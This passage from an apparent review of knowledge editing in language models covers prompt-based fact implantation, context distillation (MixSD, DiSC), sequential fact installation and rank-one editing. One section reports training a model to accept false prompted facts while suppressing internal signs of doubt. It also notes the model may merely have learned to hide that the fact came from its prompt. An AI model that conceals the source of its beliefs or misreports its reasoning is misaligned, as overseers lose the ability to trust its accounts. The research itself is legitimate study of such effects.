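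In context distillation, the student never sees the prompt during training, so it can't tie its answers to an instruction in the prompt. But the teacher's replies can contain signs that it is pretending, as Gao and colleagues found when they gave their teacher bare facts.

### Training a model to accept its prompt

Training can change how readily a model drops a fact given in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B to accept whatever fact appears between two markers in its system prompt. Each training example put a false fact between the markers, followed by a document that treated the fact as true, and they trained the model only on the document. They added some true facts and ordinary conversations so that the model would behave normally when no fact was marked and ignore marked facts that were irrelevant.

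They then tested the model on facts it had never trained on. An answer counted toward the belief rate only if it agreed with the fact and neither the answer nor the model's reasoning cited the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made the task easier. On false claims from two public datasets, one of them RippleEdits, the rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000.

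To look for hidden doubt, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a middle-layer state would affect the model's final state and translates the result into words. They measured how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the lens's output while the model processed an answer. In the original model, a false fact in the prompt produced many such words. In the trained model, it produced about as few as an implanted fact does in a document-trained model. The original model rarely wrote answers that accepted the false fact, so they had it process the trained model's answers instead, and those answers could have produced some of the words that signal doubt. However, the pattern was similar when the models had processed only the prompt.

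The lens and the standard truth probe therefore give different results for ordinary prompting, since the probe usually classified prompted facts as true. The two studies used different models and facts, and a probe trained to classify finished statements may miss doubts that arise while a model is answering.

In one test, the user asked the model whether it was sure of a fact, then said that authoritative sources stated the opposite. The trained model kept to the fact more often than the original model with the same prompt, but still less often than models trained on documents about the fact. Further training that rewarded it for following the fact without citing the prompt made it more resistant to this pressure. But that reward measures almost the same thing as the belief rate, so the model may only have learned to stop mentioning its source.

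A model trained this way might make a better teacher for distillation, because its answers would contain fewer signs of doubt or pretense. Sutradhar and Roger didn't try this. In their experiments, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed about 90% of the facts after training on 1,000 or more, but the share of answers that followed the fact without citing the prompt never rose above 20%. Students of this larger model could therefore learn to attribute the fact to a prompt they had never seen, as some of Shenfeld and colleagues' students did.

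## What distillation and editing do to other knowledge

Installing a fact can damage a model's other knowledge in three ways. It can change related facts. For example, teaching a model that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome may lead it to place the Louvre there too. It can also weaken general skills, such as solving math problems or following instructions. And when a model learns facts one after another, later facts can displace earlier ones, so a model that has learned where Adam Jacobson was born may no longer be able to give his birthplace after twenty more updates.

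Neither method is consistently better at preserving neighboring facts. ROME did better than distillation in the 2022 test on CounterFact and worse in the 2023 one. General skills and earlier facts matter more to a developer who wants to keep updating the same model, and the results for those differ more.

### Why matching the model's own predictions should do less harm

Fine-tuning, unlike distillation, raises the probability of every word in its text. It should therefore disturb a model most when the text contains many words the model wouldn't have chosen, whether or not those words carry the new fact.

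In *MixSD*'s fine-tuning data on new facts, the original model gave 27% to 42% of the tokens a probability below about 0.03%. The paper's method, also called MixSD, lowers this share by fine-tuning the model on answers it generates itself. At each token, the model generates one candidate with the correct answer in its prompt and one without it, and a random draw decides between them. When 30% of the draws went to the candidate generated without the answer, 4% to 8% of the tokens fell below that probability threshold.

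The table gives average scores on five tests of math, programming and general knowledge, after the models learned facts about invented entities. Every trained model in the table recalled at least 89% of the new facts.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 82.6 | 72.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the given answers | 14.3 | 43.2 | 46.1 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 5.1 | 60.6 | 61.8 |
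| Fine-tuning on the prompted model's answers | 8.6 | 76.4 | 66.7 |
| MixSD, half of the draws to each | 40.3 | 77.5 | 72.4 |

In the two larger models, training on the prompted model's own answers avoided most of the damage, as expected. In the smallest model it didn't help, and on-policy distillation did more harm than fine-tuning. A model's own predictions are therefore a safer target only if the model is good enough at using its prompt, and even then on-policy distillation lost 10 to 22 points.

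Many of the fine-tuned models' errors came from new facts turning up where they didn't belong. After the 1.7-billion-parameter model learned a larger set of facts, about half of its wrong answers on a general knowledge test named invented entities from the training data. Nearly all the others were short, formulaic answers without any reasoning. With MixSD, invented entities appeared in at most 3.4% of the errors.

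The loss of skills correlated weakly with how far training moved the weights (0.02 to 0.34, depending on model size). It correlated more strongly (0.56 to 0.82) with the direction of the change, measured by how far it lay along the parameters that most affect the model's predictions on the general tests. A small update along those parameters can therefore do more harm than a larger update in another direction.

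### Splitting documents instead of generating text

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, apply context distillation to whole documents without writing any questions or continuations. Their method, DiSC (Distillation via Split Contexts), picks five sentences from a document. The teacher reads everything before the chosen sentence $s_i$, and the student reads only the sentence itself. With $I$ as the set of chosen sentences, training minimizes

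$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} D_{KL}\left(p_0(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}) \,\|\, p_\theta(s_i)\right)$$

where the divergence compares the two models' predictions for the tokens of $s_i$. If a news story gives Adam Jacobson's birthplace in its second sentence and mentions his savings in dollars in its fifth, the student can learn the connection from the teacher's predictions for the fifth.

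The design has two weak points. The teacher doesn't see a fact in advance if it appears only in the last sentence, so the student can't learn it from the teacher's predictions. And if the fifth sentence began with "He", the student would have no name to connect with the dollars. The 2023 distillation method avoided the second problem by putting the name in front of the text.

The tests covered four models that had already gone through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models learned from 5,000 invented news stories that contradict existing knowledge, or from 3,226 biomedical documents. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the news stories:

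| Method | New facts | Following instructions | Math | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate that teaches most | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate that limits damage | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| Distillation on generated continuations | 32.1 | 79.4 | 49.2 | 82.3 |
| DiSC | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

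DiSC taught the model 8 points more of the new facts than fine-tuning at a lower learning rate did, with about the same damage to other abilities. DiSC lowered the model's scores by 3.0 points in following instructions and 5.5 in math, while the lower-rate fine-tuning lowered them by 4.0 and 4.6. (Both DiSC losses are under 5 according to the paper's text, but its results table lists 5.5 for math.) At the learning rate that taught the most facts, fine-tuning lowered the scores by 14.9 and 25.4 points. Much of the gap between that result and DiSC's comes from the learning rate.

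DiSC also scored highest on the new material in all eight combinations of model and corpus when Padmanabhan and colleagues chose each method's learning rate to limit damage. Its lead over the next best method ranged from 0.8 to 9.1 points. The biomedical test has only 209 questions, so a one-point lead there is about two questions. The news test uses multiple-choice questions to check whether the model remembers the new fact and prefers it to the outdated one, so it provides little evidence about propagation.

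Fine-tuning mostly damaged the skills that post-training had added. Models tended to lose more on the tests where post-training had helped them more, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 for three of the models and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. Post-training had lowered Qwen3-8B's score on one reasoning test from 56.5 to 47.4, and fine-tuning on news stories raised it to 53.9. Fine-tuning on raw documents seems to return a model partway to its state before post-training. Distillation uses the post-trained model itself as the target, which may be why it preserves these skills better.

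Other results complicate the explanation based on unlikely words. After fine-tuning on its own rewrites of the news stories, again at a high learning rate, Qwen2.5-7B lost 16.8 points in instruction following and 21.6 in math, about as much as with the original stories. Larger shifts in the model's predictions on the training text correlated with greater loss of skills for the news stories, but mostly with smaller loss for the biomedical documents. Each correlation is based on only six training runs.

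### Twenty facts in sequence

DiSC trains on a whole corpus at once. New facts often arrive one at a time, and the strongest evidence against a general advantage for distillation comes from a test of that situation. O'Neill and colleagues installed twenty invented facts in Qwen3-4B, one after another, and then asked about the first nineteen:

| Training used for every fact | Correct answers, facts 1–19 |
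|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on one repeated statement | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 27% |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on 24 varied examples | 46% |

These strict scores require the model to use a fact, not just state it. For example, after learning that the metal Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10°C, the model has to conclude that a Zorvathine container would melt while holding liquid nitrogen.

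Training eight times as much on the repeated statement did not consistently improve answers to questions that apply the fact. Training on 24 different recall questions and rewordings reduced the gap between lenient and strict scores from 27.4 to 5.4 points, even though none of these examples applied the fact. Lenient scores count a bare statement of the fact as correct, which strict scores do not.

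All three forms of distillation used the same varied prompts as the best fine-tuning run, so a lack of variety can't explain their lower scores. But the methods differed in more than their training loss. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote both the fine-tuning answers and the test questions, while the distilled students learned from a 4-billion-parameter teacher. That teacher was the model after all the earlier updates, so it could pass accumulated damage on to the next student.

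The result still matters in practice, because a developer can easily have a stronger model write varied examples. DiSC beat fine-tuning on raw documents, which is a weaker baseline than fine-tuning on examples written to present the same fact in different ways.

O'Neill and colleagues also varied the training of early and later facts separately. They installed one fact, then ten more, and tested the first. The table gives strict accuracy on that first fact, averaged over 24 choices of fact and three runs:

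| Training of the first fact | Later facts: repeated statement | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the first fact survived depended almost entirely on how the later facts were trained. Using varied examples for the later facts raised the first fact's score by 37.6 points on average, while using them for the first fact made no clear difference. A developer therefore can't protect a fact just by installing it well. Part of the effect may come from update size, since 24 steps on one repeated sentence change the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples.

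Even when a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, the sentence stating that fact typically kept 69% of its log-probability gain from the original training. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact. Interference between the updates seems a less likely cause of the forgetting, because restricting each update to directions that earlier ones hadn't used barely changed the results.

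Even the best method damaged general skills. After the model was taught twenty facts with varied examples, its score on 100 unrelated questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. It also became worse at using a new fact in its prompt, with strict accuracy falling from 83.3% to 73.9%. The twenty one-sentence facts did more damage to this model than 5,000 news stories did to the models trained with DiSC, probably because each update trained intensively on a single fact.

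### Repeated rank-one edits

Rank-one methods can preserve general skills well when they install many facts at once, but they have trouble doing so when they make edits one after another. *MixSD* reports that when MEMIT overwrote facts from MQuAKE, it left general skills almost unchanged but installed only 53% to 70% of the new facts. Fine-tuning installed more of them but reduced the average score on general skills to between 7.8% and 39.4%.

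Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, made 2,000 successive edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT and two other methods. The Frobenius norm of each edited matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) kept growing, and performance on other tasks declined. Ordinary fine-tuning also increases norms, but throughout the model, whereas editing enlarges only a few matrices, which upsets the balance between layers. After 2,000 ROME edits at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, the residual stream vectors at layer 40 had shrunk to about half their original length and changed direction.

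*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why some editing methods keep working over more edits than others. If MEMIT edits one fact at a time and ignores the earlier ones, each correction to the weight matrix can be as large as the last, so the total correction can grow in proportion to the number of edits.

AlphaEdit also penalizes changes to earlier edits, which adds the keys of those edits to the matrix that the formula inverts. That matrix grows roughly in proportion to the number of edits $t$, so the correction for edit $t$ shrinks like $1/t$. The sizes of the corrections therefore add up roughly like $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/t$, which grows without bound, but only as fast as the logarithm of $t$.

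Liu and colleagues instead recompute the whole correction whenever a new fact arrives:

$$\Delta_t = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i k_i^T\right)\left(C_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i k_i^T\right)^{-1}$$

This is MEMIT's formula for installing all $t$ facts together, so the order in which they arrive doesn't matter. Both sums grow at most in proportion to $t$, and the growth cancels out, so the total correction stays within a fixed limit. The method needs to store only running totals, not every past key. The proof assumes that keys and errors stay bounded and that the keys cover all directions. The match with batch editing is exact only if edits to one layer don't change the inputs to the next edited layer. In standard MEMIT they do change those inputs, so the match isn't exact.

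MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 single edits to Llama 3 8B. The new method prevented collapse in Qwen3-8B through 10,000 CounterFact edits, but it did little for paraphrases and neighboring facts. After all 10,000 edits, the model still gave the new answer in 91.3% of cases and scored 70.5% on a general knowledge test, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000. But it gave the new answer to only 49.0% of paraphrased prompts and kept its original answer on 8.8% of prompts about other facts. Those two scores were already low after 1,000 edits, at 54.4% and 11.3%.

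AlphaEdit delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. Suresh and Hariharan edited Llama 3 8B in batches of 100 and found that its score on the same kind of general knowledge test fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits. The model also became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that only sound dangerous. In GPT-J, 48% of edits succeeded at the 5,000 mark and 98% at 10,000, a recovery they couldn't explain.

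One reason for the decline is that AlphaEdit estimates the protected directions from a limited sample of keys. According to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), small errors leak through the projection and add up over successive edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) argues that AlphaEdit also protects the wrong directions, because it chooses them from stored facts, while repeated edits mainly disturb directions that general abilities depend on.

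Later methods spread edits across the network to avoid the collapse. *HiEdit* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose which layers to edit for each fact, and its examples show Llama 3 8B still answering correctly after 20,000 edits. In the same comparison, a model with 8,000 AlphaEdit edits answered a question about a river crossing with "Carrick Roads" and then kept repeating "Carr". *LOKI* (2026) also chooses layers for each fact and, unlike AlphaEdit, doesn't need to store information about past edits. It keeps most edits working, but preserves unrelated answers less well than some methods that store edits in a separate memory.

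### What each fact costs

Rank-one editing usually requires a long precomputation, after which each fact adds little time. For GPT-J, the usual MEMIT precomputation takes 36 hours, or minutes with the smaller sample of text that Gupta and colleagues tested. Meng and colleagues then needed 6.5 hours to compute target values for 10,000 facts and 0.9 hours to update the weights, or about 2.7 seconds per fact. Including the full precomputation raises this to about 16 seconds per fact. Adding only ten facts would take more than three and a half hours per fact.

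Distillation has little fixed cost but spends much more on each fact. These figures come from different models and hardware, so they show only the rough scale:

| Method | Text to generate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | Short random openings | 2.7 seconds per fact, after precomputation |
| CODE, 7- to 8-billion-parameter models | A story and sample reasoning, plus the student's replies | 55 seconds per fact in a batch of 90, 569 seconds alone |
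| Multi-step distillation, Qwen3-32B | A story and about 55 questions with three answers each | 0.6 GPU hours per fact |
| DiSC | None | One pass through the teacher and one training step per document |
| Doc-to-LoRA, Gemma 2 2B | None, once its network is trained | Under one second per document |

*Doc-to-LoRA* moves much of the computation to an earlier stage. Its developers train a separate 309-million-parameter network to read a document and output the LoRA correction that distillation would have produced. On short passages, the corrected model reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. The method beat ordinary distillation when both had little computing time, but training the network requires a large collection of documents, questions and answers.

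Moving a text from the prompt into the weights saves more when the text is long. "Adam Jacobson was born in the U.S." takes up about ten tokens, so moving it saves almost nothing per question. With Gemma 2 2B, keeping a 128,000-token text in the prompt took more than 12 GB of extra memory, while a Doc-to-LoRA correction took under 50 MB. A collection of 10,000 one-sentence facts would be about as long, but a search system could put only the few relevant sentences in the prompt. Distillation therefore saves the most when many questions depend on the whole of the same long text.
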